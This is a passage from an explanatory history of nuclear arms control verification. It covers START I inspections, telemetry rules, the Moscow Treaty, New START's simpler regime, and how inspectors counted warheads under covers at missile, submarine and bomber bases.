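The exhibitions had to come first, because an inspector who does not know the length of an SS-25 canister cannot recognize one under a tarpaulin. The two sides agreed to hold most of them within 240 days of signing the treaty, without waiting for it to take effect. Baseline inspections then checked the initial numbers in the data base. After that, the two sides added new weapons and facilities through notices and removed old ones through elimination and closure, with inspections to check both. More than one kind of check could therefore expose a false entry. If Russia had closed a base on paper and kept missiles there, it would have faced a close-out inspection within two months and possibly further visits for the rest of the treaty's life.

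Suspect-site inspections under START I were narrower than their name suggests. Thomson counts three such sites on each side, all on an agreed list. The United States could not inspect a warehouse in Siberia because satellite images showed something odd there. Each suspect-site visit also used up one of the 15 data update inspections.

The three quotas together allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections a year, or about 400 over the treaty's life. Baseline, new facility, post-dispersal, elimination and close-out inspections were in addition to these.

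As under the INF Treaty, a typical team had ten inspectors and 24 hours at the site, and a short-notice team named its destination only after landing. START I allowed an eight-hour extension. The team could then go on to a second site without leaving the country, and that site got no more warning than the first.

Each side could have up to 400 inspectors on its approved list and 300 monitors for the factory gates. The limits spared the FBI some work, since it had to check the background of every Soviet on the lists. The host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but it could reject an inspector only for a criminal charge, a conviction or a past expulsion. The Americans worried less about inspectors than monitors because inspectors stayed more briefly and had less freedom of movement.

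### Tape measures and closed canisters

Most of the equipment was simple. The US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed an American team 15 measuring tapes, ten plumb bobs, two cameras and a set of neutron detectors, among other things. The host supplied the satellite navigation receivers. Inspectors took each measurement at least twice, repeating it until two results were within one percent of each other. They could look through the viewfinder, but an escort took the picture.

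Inspectors could have a missile canister opened if the host declared it empty, but could only view and measure one declared full, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles and Structures*.

This makes sense because a side gained little by pretending that an empty canister was full. The treaty counted every canister as containing a missile from the time it left the factory until the side launched that missile or removed it for destruction, so the lie would only use up the side's own allowance. A missile in a supposedly empty canister would be an extra one. Inspectors could therefore look inside the canisters where a lie would help the host, while the host kept the canisters holding its working missiles closed.

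### From the factory gate to destruction

Mobile missiles were the hardest to count. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that the United States was not sure how many the Soviet Union had built before the treaty, and feared that some were hidden. START I limited each side to 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and 110 non-deployed launchers for them, which restricted how quickly either side could add to its force. The treaty also set up what CRS calls "something of a 'cradle-to-grave' monitoring regime."

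Two hypothetical SS-25s illustrate what this regime could find. The first left the Votkinsk plant in 1995, and Russia declared it. The second left the plant in 1986, before the American monitors arrived, and went straight to a secret depot.

The first missile has one serial number on its canister and another on its first stage. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* required Russia to record which canister number matched which first-stage number, and to give the number to the American monitors before the missile came through the gate. The monitors would have caught a second missile leaving in 1995, but they arrived too late to catch the one that left in 1986.

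Within 48 hours of the declared missile's arrival at its base, Russia reports the journey and the serial number. If Russia later moves the missile to another base, it must also report the missile's position at least once every four days while the missile is outside a deployment area. Russia sends no such reports for the hidden missile. That missile is safe from detection in its depot, but if it moves, a satellite might photograph it on a road where Russia has reported no missile.

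A data update inspection can expose the hidden missile only if Russia has brought it to the base. The inspectors count the launchers, read the serial numbers, and can measure the shelters to make sure there is no room for extra launchers. As under the INF Treaty, the United States can also ask Russia to display the launchers in the open for US satellites. It can do this up to seven times a year, but Russia now has 12 hours instead of six to bring the launchers into view. That might be enough time to drive an extra launcher into the woods, especially as Russia does not have to give notice of ordinary training drives within the deployment area.

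Russia could also have copied the declared missile's number onto the hidden one. The copy would have passed inspection unless the inspectors found both missiles or knew that the declared one was elsewhere. Copying would have been easiest with missiles built before the treaty was signed, which had numbers only on their canisters. But if Russia had merely swapped the two missiles, it would still have had one at the base and one in hiding.

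An *exercise dispersal* offered a better chance to slip the extra missile into the force. Mobile launchers left their restricted areas and spread out over a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Russia could hold no more than two such exercises in any two calendar years, each lasting at most 30 days. It had to report the start within 18 hours and the end within eight hours.

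American inspectors could then choose up to 40 percent of the bases involved, with at least one for each type of missile. They checked the serial numbers, and Russia had to account for any launcher that had not returned. If the hidden missile came back with the others, inspectors had up to a 40 percent chance of visiting its base right away, and they might still find it later in an ordinary inspection. If it went back to its depot, inspectors would find nothing wrong during the post-dispersal inspection.

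When the declared missile reached the end of its life, Russia gave 30 days' notice, quoting the serial number, and destroyed the missile at a declared site. American inspectors could read the number on the first stage once the missile was out of its canister. This made it harder for Russia to destroy an old missile in a newer one's canister and keep the newer missile.

The hidden missile could thus escape every step by staying in its depot, where only satellites or a human source might find it. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the regime would not have stopped a determined effort to hide some missiles. But a permanently hidden missile was of limited military use, because Russia could not take it to a declared workshop or train with it at a base without risking discovery, and missiles deteriorate without maintenance. This was one reason American officials worried less by 2010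 about any missiles that might have escaped the first count.

### Suspending inspections in a crisis

Either side could declare an *operational dispersal*, in which it moved its missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases to protect them from attack. While the dispersal lasted, that side could suspend inspections, open displays and nearly all notices. The only notices it still had to give were warnings of missile test flights, which a 1988 agreement required.

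The treaty set no limit on how often or for how long a side could disperse its forces, although the two governments stated that they would do so only in a crisis, and rarely. The other side regained its right to inspect four days after the dispersing side reported that the dispersal was over. It could also ask for two extra open displays within the next 30 days.

The exemption made military sense, because mobile missiles survive by staying hidden and no government would report their positions when it feared an attack. But it also meant that the United States and Russia would have lost most of the information they received under the treaty just when they trusted each other least.

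### Telemetry

START I needed telemetry because it counted warheads by type of missile. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles that any missile of that type had carried in a flight test. The treaty counted rehearsed releases as well as real ones. A missile that released three reentry vehicles and went through the release procedure seven more times without dropping anything counted as a ten-warhead missile. Radar might detect the three objects, but telemetry was probably the clearest evidence of the seven rehearsals.

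Analysts can use a missile's acceleration to calculate its weight. Acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, so an analyst who knows two of these can work out the third. Suppose the dispensing mechanism, the part that releases the reentry vehicles, weighs 2,000 kilograms with its load and its engine produces 1,000 newtons of thrust. It accelerates at 0.50 metres per second squared. After it releases a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle, the same thrust accelerates it at 0.56 metres per second squared. An analyst can tell from the change that the missile released something and how much it weighed. The same reasoning, applied to the whole flight, gives the launch weight and the throw-weight.

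The parties needed throw-weight figures to check the limit of 3,600 metric tons and to count warheads on some new missiles. A side might test a large missile with one reentry vehicle and later load several more. To discourage this, the treaty set a minimum warhead count equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A new single-warhead missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms would therefore count as having at least four warheads.

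SALT II had banned encryption only where it impeded verification, which left the testing side to decide what that meant. START I instead required each side to broadcast everything it measured in a flight test, and banned four ways of keeping the signals from the other side:

- encryption, which turns the measurements into code;
- jamming, which drowns the signal in noise;
- narrow directional beaming, which aims the signal so that foreign receivers miss it;
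- encapsulation, which stores the data in a capsule that the testing side later recovers.

A side also could not send data about the missile's stages through a transmitter in a reentry vehicle.

The rules on flight-test data had two gaps. The testing side chose what to measure, so it could avoid revealing something by not measuring it, though this would have wasted part of an expensive test because engineers need measurements to find out whether a missile works. Each side could also encrypt or encapsulate its data on up to 11 flight tests a year, including no more than four of any one missile type that had flown with a dispensing mechanism. This lower limit protected access to data from the tests that mattered most for counting warheads.

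Even an open broadcast is hard to record from outside the country, because a listening post may miss the start of a flight or lose the signal. A declassified memo from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, described what the United States could collect from Soviet tests as "adequate but not robust" and recommended exchanging tapes to improve it (*Telemetry Signal Parameters*).

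Under the final treaty, the side conducting a test handed over tapes of all the telemetry it had broadcast. If a tape was incomplete or too poor in quality to use, the other side had 60 days to complain. The two countries also supplied each other with machines to play the tapes, under the US State Department's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback*. The receiving government could not publish the data without agreement, according to the department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

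A tape alone is a long string of numbers, so the testing side also had to provide *interpretive data* within 65 days of the flight. These data explained how it had arranged and encoded the signal, where to find the measurements needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of reentry vehicles, and how to convert those measurements into physical units. The testing side had to hand over the whole recording but did not have to explain any other measurements in it. This was a practical compromise between what verification required and what intelligence services wanted.

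### Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine

The Soviet Union broke up five months after Gorbachev signed the treaty, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. On 23 May 1992 these four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon. According to Thomson, the four jointly took on the Soviet Union's obligations and agreed to divide the treaty's limits among themselves. All four accepted American inspections on their territory and joined the treaty's compliance commission.

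Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. In separate letters to Bush, their presidents pledged to remove all nuclear weapons and eliminate all strategic arms on their territory within START I's seven-year reduction period.

START I could not take effect until all five countries had ratified it, so the arrangement gave each of the new countries a say over when inspections could begin. The treaty did not take effect until December 1994. But the arrangement made the inspectors' eventual task simpler in the three new countries other than Russia. Once the last weapons were gone, the permitted number there would be zero, so any strategic missile that inspectors found would be a violation.

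## 2002 to 2011: the Moscow Treaty without verification, and New START's simpler regime

In May 2002, while START I inspections were still running, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own. President George W. Bush had announced the previous November that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, whatever Russia did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, he thought a handshake would be enough but offered to "write it down on a piece of paper."

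President Vladimir Putin wanted a binding treaty because Russia expected to shrink its arsenal anyway for lack of money, and a treaty would commit the United States to cuts after Bush left office. Russian negotiators also asked for counting rules, elimination rules and verification like those in START. The final treaty was binding but included none of these provisions.

The three-page Moscow Treaty set one limit, requiring each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012. It set no interim limits, so either side could stop or reverse its cuts before then. The treaty expired on the same day, so each side had to meet the limit only for that day. New START replaced the treaty nearly two years earlier, so the limit never took effect.

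The two sides did not agree on what counted as a strategic nuclear warhead, and the treaty referred only to earlier statements by the two presidents. According to the official analysis that Bush sent to the Senate, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), the United States would count warheads on missiles in their launchers and weapons loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares. Russia never stated conclusively how it would make its reductions.

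The choice of definition greatly affected the warhead count. The United States planned to exclude the warheads for two submarines in overhaul, four submarines converted to carry conventional weapons, and bombers assigned to conventional units. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the same force would total nearly 4,000 warheads if all of these were included.

### Rumsfeld's case against verification

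Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 July 2002. He held up START I, which he said had taken nine years to negotiate and ran to 700 pages, and then the three pages of the new treaty. As Rumsfeld (2002), in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty*, explained, the administration had three reasons for leaving out detailed verification:

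- There was no way "on Earth" to verify what Russia was doing with all its warheads.
- Neither side had an interest in cheating, since the treaty only recorded cuts that both had already decided to make.
- Verification would create another forum for bitter arguments about compliance.

The claim that verification was impossible was true of stored warheads, but the Moscow Treaty limited deployed ones. In New START, signed eight years later, the United States and Russia agreed to let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles.

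Rumsfeld's argument about interests was better, and Senator Joseph Biden challenged it. *Moving Towards a Post-Arms Control Relationship* (2002), Rumsfeld's prepared statement, presented the difference in length between the treaties as a measure of how much more the two countries now trusted each other. Biden pointed out that the administration had just declined to certify that Russia was committed to its existing arms control agreements, which was holding up American money for destroying Russian chemical weapons. He asked how the administration could then sign a treaty based on trust. Rumsfeld replied that the treaty did not require trust, because the United States would make the cuts even if Russia backed out. Biden asked why he had then brought up trust.

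Biden won the exchange, but Rumsfeld's reply made some sense, because a limit that neither side wants to exceed needs little checking. However, interests can change in ten years, and a government that cannot check the limit may be slow to notice. Rumsfeld himself told the senators that the United States should expect surprises, and used this to argue for flexibility in its own forces.

It is unclear how much verification the administration wanted. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote in testimony quoted by the Arms Control Association that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures." The Congressional Research Service reports that American negotiators suggested more detailed exchanges of information and visits to particular sites, while Russia wanted a formal system. Powell may have regarded the American suggestions as "transparency" rather than verification. The two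 sides agreed to continue the discussion after signing, but did not resume it until 2006, when they began to consider what would follow START I.

### Why START I could not check the new limit

In a letter to the Senate, Bush wrote that START I's verification regime would provide the "foundation for confidence" in the new reductions. The analysis he sent with it was more carefully worded and stated that START I's provisions "do not extend to the Moscow Treaty."

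START I inspectors could establish only the maximum number of warheads on a missile. Suppose Russia had 100 missiles of a type that START I counted as carrying ten warheads each. An inspector could confirm that a missile held no more than ten, but the host could cover the front end so that he could not tell whether it held ten or four. Even after a successful inspection, the 100 missiles might have had 1,000 warheads or 400. This was enough for START I, which counted 1,000 in either case, but the Moscow Treaty limited the actual number.

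Warhead counts under START I and the Moscow Treaty could differ widely. In July 2009 the United States declared more than 5,900 warheads under START I, while the Pentagon put the number under the Moscow Treaty below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both figures could be correct, but Russia could not have confirmed the lower one by inspection.

The dates were also mismatched, because START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit applied. In December 2004, Arms Control Wonk's *IC Can't Verify Moscow Treaty* discussed a news report that American intelligence agencies could not verify the treaty's terms.

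### Fourteen months without a verification regime

START I expired on 5 December 2009, before its replacement was ready. On 4 December the two governments had promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty, but the promise gave inspectors no right to visit any site. Data exchanges and most notifications also stopped.

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, the Russian parliament followed in January, and the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The two sides then had 45 days to exchange their first data. Inspections could not begin until 60 days after the treaty took effect, so the gap in inspections lasted about 16 months.

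Two weeks before START I expired, Republican Senator Jon Kyl warned in a Senate speech that the United States would lose a significant source of information (Kyl, 2009). Supporters of New START agreed. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton argued for quick ratification to "get our inspectors back on the ground," The Washington Times (2010) reported. Supporters of the treaty also pointed out that Kyl had praised the Moscow Treaty in 2003 for having no monitoring provisions. His positions were less contradictory than they suggested, since START I's inspections were still running in 2003.

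The 14-month gap probably did little harm to American knowledge of Russia's missiles. Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, so it would have added about eight during the gap. START I's last data, from July 2009, served as the baseline for New START, and the Congressional Research Service thought they were unlikely to have changed much. A longer gap would have been more serious. In *New START Verification* (2010), written during the gap, Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association expected the benefits of 15 years of inspections to fade.

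### What changed from START I

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The negotiators added the third limit so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers to load in a crisis. Submarines in overhaul, which the United States had left out of its Moscow Treaty count, now used up part of the 800.

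New START dropped START I's separate limits on throw-weight, heavy ICBMs and mobile ICBMs. Each side had seven years to reach the new totals and could choose its own mix of weapons.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Types of inspection | Nine, plus three types of exhibition | Two, plus exhibitions |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28: 15 data update or suspect-site, 10 reentry vehicle, 3 at formerly declared facilities | 18: ten Type One, eight Type Two |
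| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70, in four countries | About 35, all in Russia |
| Host's time to get a team to its chosen site | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Warheads counted on a missile | A set number for its type | The number actually on it |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
| New missiles leaving a plant | Resident monitors counted mobile ICBMs | 48 hours' notice for every solid-fuelled missile |
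| Notices about mobile missiles | Moves between facilities, and exercises | Moves between facilities only |
| Telemetry | Nearly every flight test | At most five launches a year |
| Open displays for satellites | Up to seven requests a year | None |

Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors checked the number of missiles, launchers or bombers and could count the warheads on one missile. Type Two inspections took place at sites, such as depots, repair plants and test ranges, that had only non-deployed or converted weapons. Inspectors could also use Type Two inspections to check closed facilities and confirm that the host had destroyed a weapon.

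Thielmann argued that a treaty should include a verification measure only if it helps check compliance with a limit. Most of the changes follow from this principle.

Telemetry is the clearest example of New START's simpler regime. START I had relied on telemetry to verify its throw-weight limit and warhead counts, but New START did not limit throw-weight and counted actual warheads. Defense Secretary Robert Gates therefore said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty.

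Russia resisted telemetry exchange because it was testing new missiles while the United States was occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. Putin, by then prime minister, also suggested that Russia should get information about American missile defences in return. Under Thielmann's principle, Russia had no claim to this information because the treaty did not limit defences, but the same principle left little basis for the American request. As a gesture of openness, the two sides agreed to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five each year, and allowed encryption on other tests.

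The new warhead limit made some records more detailed. START I counted identical missiles as having the same number of warheads, so replacing one with another in a silo did not change the total. Under New START, two identical missiles might count differently, for example if one carried a single warhead and the other carried three. Each side therefore had to declare the number on each missile, which is probably one reason the negotiators extended serial numbers from mobile ICBMs to all missiles and heavy bombers.

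Bombers were an exception to the new counting rule. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the two sides agreed to count one warhead per bomber as a compromise, since a bomber could carry many more. They accepted this partly because bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

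Other provisions disappeared because the two countries already had the information. The United States had inspected Russia's facilities for 15 years and did not need another round of baseline inspections. It had also counted missiles at Votkinsk long enough to stop fearing a large stock of spares. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said this fear had "proven not to be a genuine worry."

Satellites had improved too. Thielmann noted that a French commercial satellite offered images at a resolution of 25 metres in 1988, while an American company claimed 36 centimetres for one launched in 2008. Secret military satellites had presumably also improved, which made it easier to replace the monitors with a requirement for 48 hours' notice.

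Much of the remaining simplification came about because Obama and Medvedev had told their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper, and because both militaries wanted fewer interruptions to normal operations. Inspectors could now check data and count warheads in one visit, so a base had to stop work once instead of twice. Inspectors had watched the final stages of a mobile missile's destruction under START I, but New START let the host collect the remains of destroyed missiles and show them to inspectors twice a year.

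### "Potemkin Village Verification"

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) is a detailed attack on the treaty by a working group of the foundation's analysts and others. Its subtitle, "Potemkin Village," refers to a false front built to impress a visitor. The paper argues that verification should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because each hidden weapon then makes a larger difference, but that New START cut the number of warheads while weakening the checks.

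This is sound as a general principle. Hiding 100 warheads would put a country less than 2 percent over a limit of 6,000, but more than 6 percent over a limit of 1,550. The principle doesn't settle whether 6 percent is enough to matter.

The working group was most worried about mobile missiles. Russia no longer had to keep them in small restricted areas, display them for satellites or let Americans count them at the factory. "The entire country can now be a missile base," the group wrote. It cited a 2005 State Department report that Russia had kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods and had moved some new launchers, without declaring them, to an area more than 60 miles from their plant. The group doubted that the United States would detect this under New START.

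The undeclared launchers are weaker evidence than they seem. The monitors at Votkinsk counted missiles, not launchers, so withdrawing the monitors probably made little difference to this violation. The SS-25s outside their bases support the group's case better, because they show that Russia could operate mobile missiles away from their usual facilities for some time.

The group also found several loopholes:

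- Inspectors could not count the warheads on mobile missiles at a maintenance facility, so Russia might declare its bases to be maintenance facilities.
- Russia could choose to share telemetry from its old missiles and encrypt the tests of its new ones.
- A host with 24 hours to prepare a site instead of nine had more time to hide something.
- Inspectors would see the remains of as few as half the missiles destroyed each year, and Russia might show them the same debris twice.

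The telemetry objection was fair, but it concerned intelligence about new missiles more than compliance with New START's limits. Calling a whole missile base a maintenance facility would have been conspicuous, since Russia would have had to declare it in the database. The extra hours gave a cheating party a real advantage. The serial numbers, if they survived the destruction, presumably made it harder to reuse debris.

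Supporters replied that the United States did not have to catch every violation. In a letter quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), Gates told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" because of the verification regime and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and respond. The United States also had spare warheads that it could put back on its missiles.

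Harold Brown had made the same case for SALT II, and it had the same weakness of depending on how much cheating one considers significant. The Washington Times (2010) reported that an American intelligence estimate had raised questions about whether the United States could detect Russian cheating. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate that he agreed cheating would matter little. A senator who accepted both statements could still vote for the treaty, but not on the grounds that it would expose every violation.

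Supporters also pointed out that START I was no longer an option and that, if the Senate rejected New START, there would be no inspections at all. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective the United States was better off with the treaty.

### Did 18 inspections do the work of 28?

Supporters claimed that New START's 18 inspections were equivalent to START I's 28. Each Type One visit combined two START I inspections, so ten counted as 20, and the eight Type Two visits brought the total to 28. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility each year, because Russia had far fewer facilities.

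The claim that inspections per site doubled depends on counting each Type One visit twice. START I allowed 28 visits to about 70 sites, or 0.4 per site. New START allowed 18 visits to about 35 sites, or 0.51 per site, an increase of a little more than a quarter. Counting Type One visits twice raises the New START figure to 0.8. The Congressional Research Service gives totals of 60 and 34 sites, which make the increase in actual visits per site smaller.

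Counting a visit twice because the team performs two tasks is reasonable when measuring how much information inspectors collect, but less so when measuring deterrence. A base commander hiding an extra missile would worry about how often inspectors might arrive, and combining two tasks in one visit does not make them arrive more often.

Many sites had closed since the breakup of the Soviet Union, so the smaller number was not an achievement of New START. If START I's quota had continued, Americans could have made 28 visits a year to the same 35 sites. Compared with that, New START reduced the chance of a visit by more than a third, although each visit could cover more.

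Another objection was that ten warhead counts a year were too few to check hundreds of missiles. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Russia had already declared the number of warheads on each missile, so inspectors only had to catch a false declaration, not estimate the total.

If Russia put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and the Americans picked one missile at random on each visit, a single inspection would have a 90 percent chance of missing the violation. The chance that all ten inspections in the first year would miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance of catching it. If Russia overloaded 20 percent of its missiles, the chance of catching it would rise to about 89 percent.

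These are good odds for so few visits, but they apply only to missiles at declared bases, and only if Russia could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived. The Heritage working group was worried about missiles hidden elsewhere, which the United States would have to find with satellites or other intelligence.

### The working record to 2020

The treaty operated smoothly for nine years. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. At 18 inspections a year each, the two countries would have made 324 in nine years, so both must have used nearly all their quota. The notifications averaged about six a day.

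The two sides also exchanged full sets of data every six months. Counting the initial declarations, this schedule gives 19 exchanges by March 2020. Inspections stopped that spring because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the data exchanges continued. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2020) published the totals from that year:

| | Limit | US, March | US, September | Russia, March | Russia, September |
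|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,373 | 1,457 | 1,326 | 1,447 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 655 | 675 | 485 | 510 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 800 | 754 | 764 |

Both countries stayed within all three limits, though the United States was at the launcher limit. Its deployed warheads rose by 84 in six months and Russia's by 121. These increases could reflect maintenance schedules rather than a buildup, because missiles removed from their launchers for maintenance did not count as deployed. One submarine returning from overhaul could add dozens of warheads to the total. The treaty required each country to report every change in a missile's status within five days.

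## Counting warheads on deployed missiles

Russia declared 1,447 deployed warheads in September 2020. Satellite images could not have verified that figure, because a missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or four. The reentry vehicles sit on a platform at the top of the missile, under a nose cone called a *shroud*, and the missile is usually inside a silo, launch tube or canister.

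Inspectors therefore had to examine the missile in person. But neither country wanted foreign officers to study its reentry vehicles, whose shape and size give clues about the weapons inside. The two sides needed a way for inspectors to count the reentry vehicles without seeing them.

### "No more than" and "exactly"

START I inspectors could confirm only a maximum number of warheads for each missile, while New START inspectors checked the declared number. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the New START system the most intrusive yet for counting nuclear warheads.

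New START gave a more accurate picture of the force on the day of an inspection, but the older START I rule had the advantage of counting more of the warheads that a country could quickly add. In the earlier example, START I counted 100 missiles as carrying ten warheads each, though they really carried four. If their owner took 600 more warheads out of storage and filled the empty places, its START I total would stay at 1,000. Its New START total would rise from 400 to 1,000, and the other side would have to detect the increase.

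New START counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, even if it contained conventional explosives. Inspectors therefore did not have to find out whether a reentry vehicle was nuclear, which would have meant examining what the host most wanted to protect.

### A count at a missile base

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the procedure began at the airport, where the inspectors named a base and the escorts told them how many of its deployed missiles were present. If fewer than half of the base's ICBMs were there, the inspectors could pick another base or go home without using up one of their yearly visits.

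The host had to restrict activity at the base within an hour of the time set for naming it. Crews could not open silo doors, move mobile launchers out of their basing areas, or start installing or removing reentry vehicles. The host had up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the base, and without these restrictions it could have used that time to remove extra warheads.

When the team arrived, an escort handed over a written declaration of the total number of warheads on the base's missiles and the number on each one. The team leader then chose a missile to inspect, also in writing. The host therefore had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check. The leader could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it held a missile, the inspectors could count its warheads too.

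At a silo base, the inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that the escorts had taken them to the right silo. They watched the door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away, and kept the rim of the silo in view. They could also check that vehicles entering the area were not carrying reentry vehicles.

The host could prepare the missile's front section for viewing in the silo or take it to another building. If the host moved it, a group of inspectors could look into the silo for up to three minutes each to check that the whole section had been removed. Inspectors searched the transport vehicle before and after the journey and followed it to the building. They then checked that no other reentry vehicles were in the building, and sealed or watched the exits.

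The host removed the shroud and covered the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight. A reentry vehicle taken off the platform during this step would still have been in the building, and the inspectors could search the room and the space under the shroud after the count, which limited the risk of concealment.

For the count itself, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five metres away. The treaty allowed three kinds of cover:

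- a hard cover with a fixed shape, which inspectors could measure beforehand;
- a soft cover, which they could see beforehand but not measure;
- a combined cover, with a hard frame and a soft outer layer, whose height and base diameter they could measure.

Each reentry vehicle normally had its own cover. The US Navy could keep using a single hard cover for the whole front section, as long as the cover had a separate cone for each reentry vehicle. An inspector might therefore see four cones on a platform and check them against a declared figure of four.

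### Showing that an object is not nuclear

A missile may also carry decoys or ballast, which inspectors could mistake for reentry vehicles under a cover. New START did not count non-nuclear objects on a missile that carried at least one nuclear reentry vehicle. The two governments assumed that nobody would have a military reason to mix nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile.

If the host declared that an object was not a reentry vehicle, the inspectors could challenge the declaration, and the host had to satisfy them that the object was not nuclear. The host could do this with a neutron detector, since the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The equipment was much the same as under START I. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a detector that counted for 150 or 1,000 seconds, and a weak neutron source to check that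 the detector worked.

The team first measured the natural background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile. The average had to be 450 counts or less, and the team used it to calculate a comparison number. They then placed the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from the object and took two readings. The object passed if their average was no higher than the comparison number.

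The cap on background radiation made the test more sensitive. With a background of 400 counts, chance alone often shifts a reading by about 20, which could hide a weak source. These shifts would be larger with a higher background.

If the object being inspected was still on the missile, the host could put up shields to block neutrons from neighboring reentry vehicles, but could not shield the object itself. To guard against tampering by either side, the inspecting country normally supplied the detectors, the host could partly take them apart beforehand, and they then stayed at the airport in tamper-proof containers.

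Inspectors could use the detector only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Because they did not use it on the warheads they were counting, the host did not have to reveal anything about the warheads' design.

START I required the host to prove more. Its definition of a reentry vehicle did not require a nuclear weapon inside, so a low neutron reading was not enough to exclude an object from the count.

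### Submarines and bombers

At a submarine base, the freeze extended five kilometres out to sea, and the host could not sail a missile submarine beyond that line or put it in dry dock. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that under START I inspectors could not choose a submarine in either place, so moving one there would have excluded it from selection.

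The inspectors chose one launch tube on a submarine. The host could open it in place or first move the submarine to another site, keeping it surfaced and in view of the inspectors. Crews often built a temporary shelter over the open hatch, and the inspectors could search the shelter for spare reentry vehicles. Inspectors could not inspect submarines on patrol, so New START let them go elsewhere only if fewer than 30 percent of the base's submarine missiles were present, a lower threshold than for ICBMs.

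At an air base, inspectors chose up to three bombers and counted the nuclear weapons on them. They would normally expect to find none, and the result did not affect the warhead total because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead. Each air base visit used one of the ten yearly Type One inspections, so inspectors could check one fewer missile that year.

### Covers that hid too much

START I also gave inspectors 15 minutes to look at a covered front section. The covers were not supposed to stop them from confirming that the missile was within its warhead limit, but the United States thought that some Russian covers did. The U.S. Department of State complained in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) that Russia had prevented inspectors from verifying that certain ICBMs carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to them.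 Some complaints on the same list dated from the treaty's first year.

The American Trident II submarine missile raised a similar concern, presumably among the Russians. Neither country agreed to show its bare reentry vehicles. Instead, each demonstrated its cover once, and they then agreed on how to check that later inspections used the same cover in the same position.

The demonstration for the Trident II took place at Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005. According to the U.S. Government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), technicians measured the distance from the top of the hard cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor and got 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the configuration. At later inspections, two pairs of inspectors would each watch the technicians repeat the measurement, and the result had to be within three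 centimetres of the original. A cover that sat much higher might have had something extra beneath it. The United States also reaffirmed that it would put no more than eight reentry vehicles on each missile while START I was in force.

The Russian SS-25 was harder to deal with. START I counted it as carrying one warhead, but its cover was 229 centimetres long and up to 134 centimetres across, so the Americans could reasonably wonder what else might fit inside. Russia demonstrated the cover at its Vypolzovo missile base in February 2006. The U.S. Government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out the procedure that followed. (The JCIC, or Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, was START I's implementation commission.)

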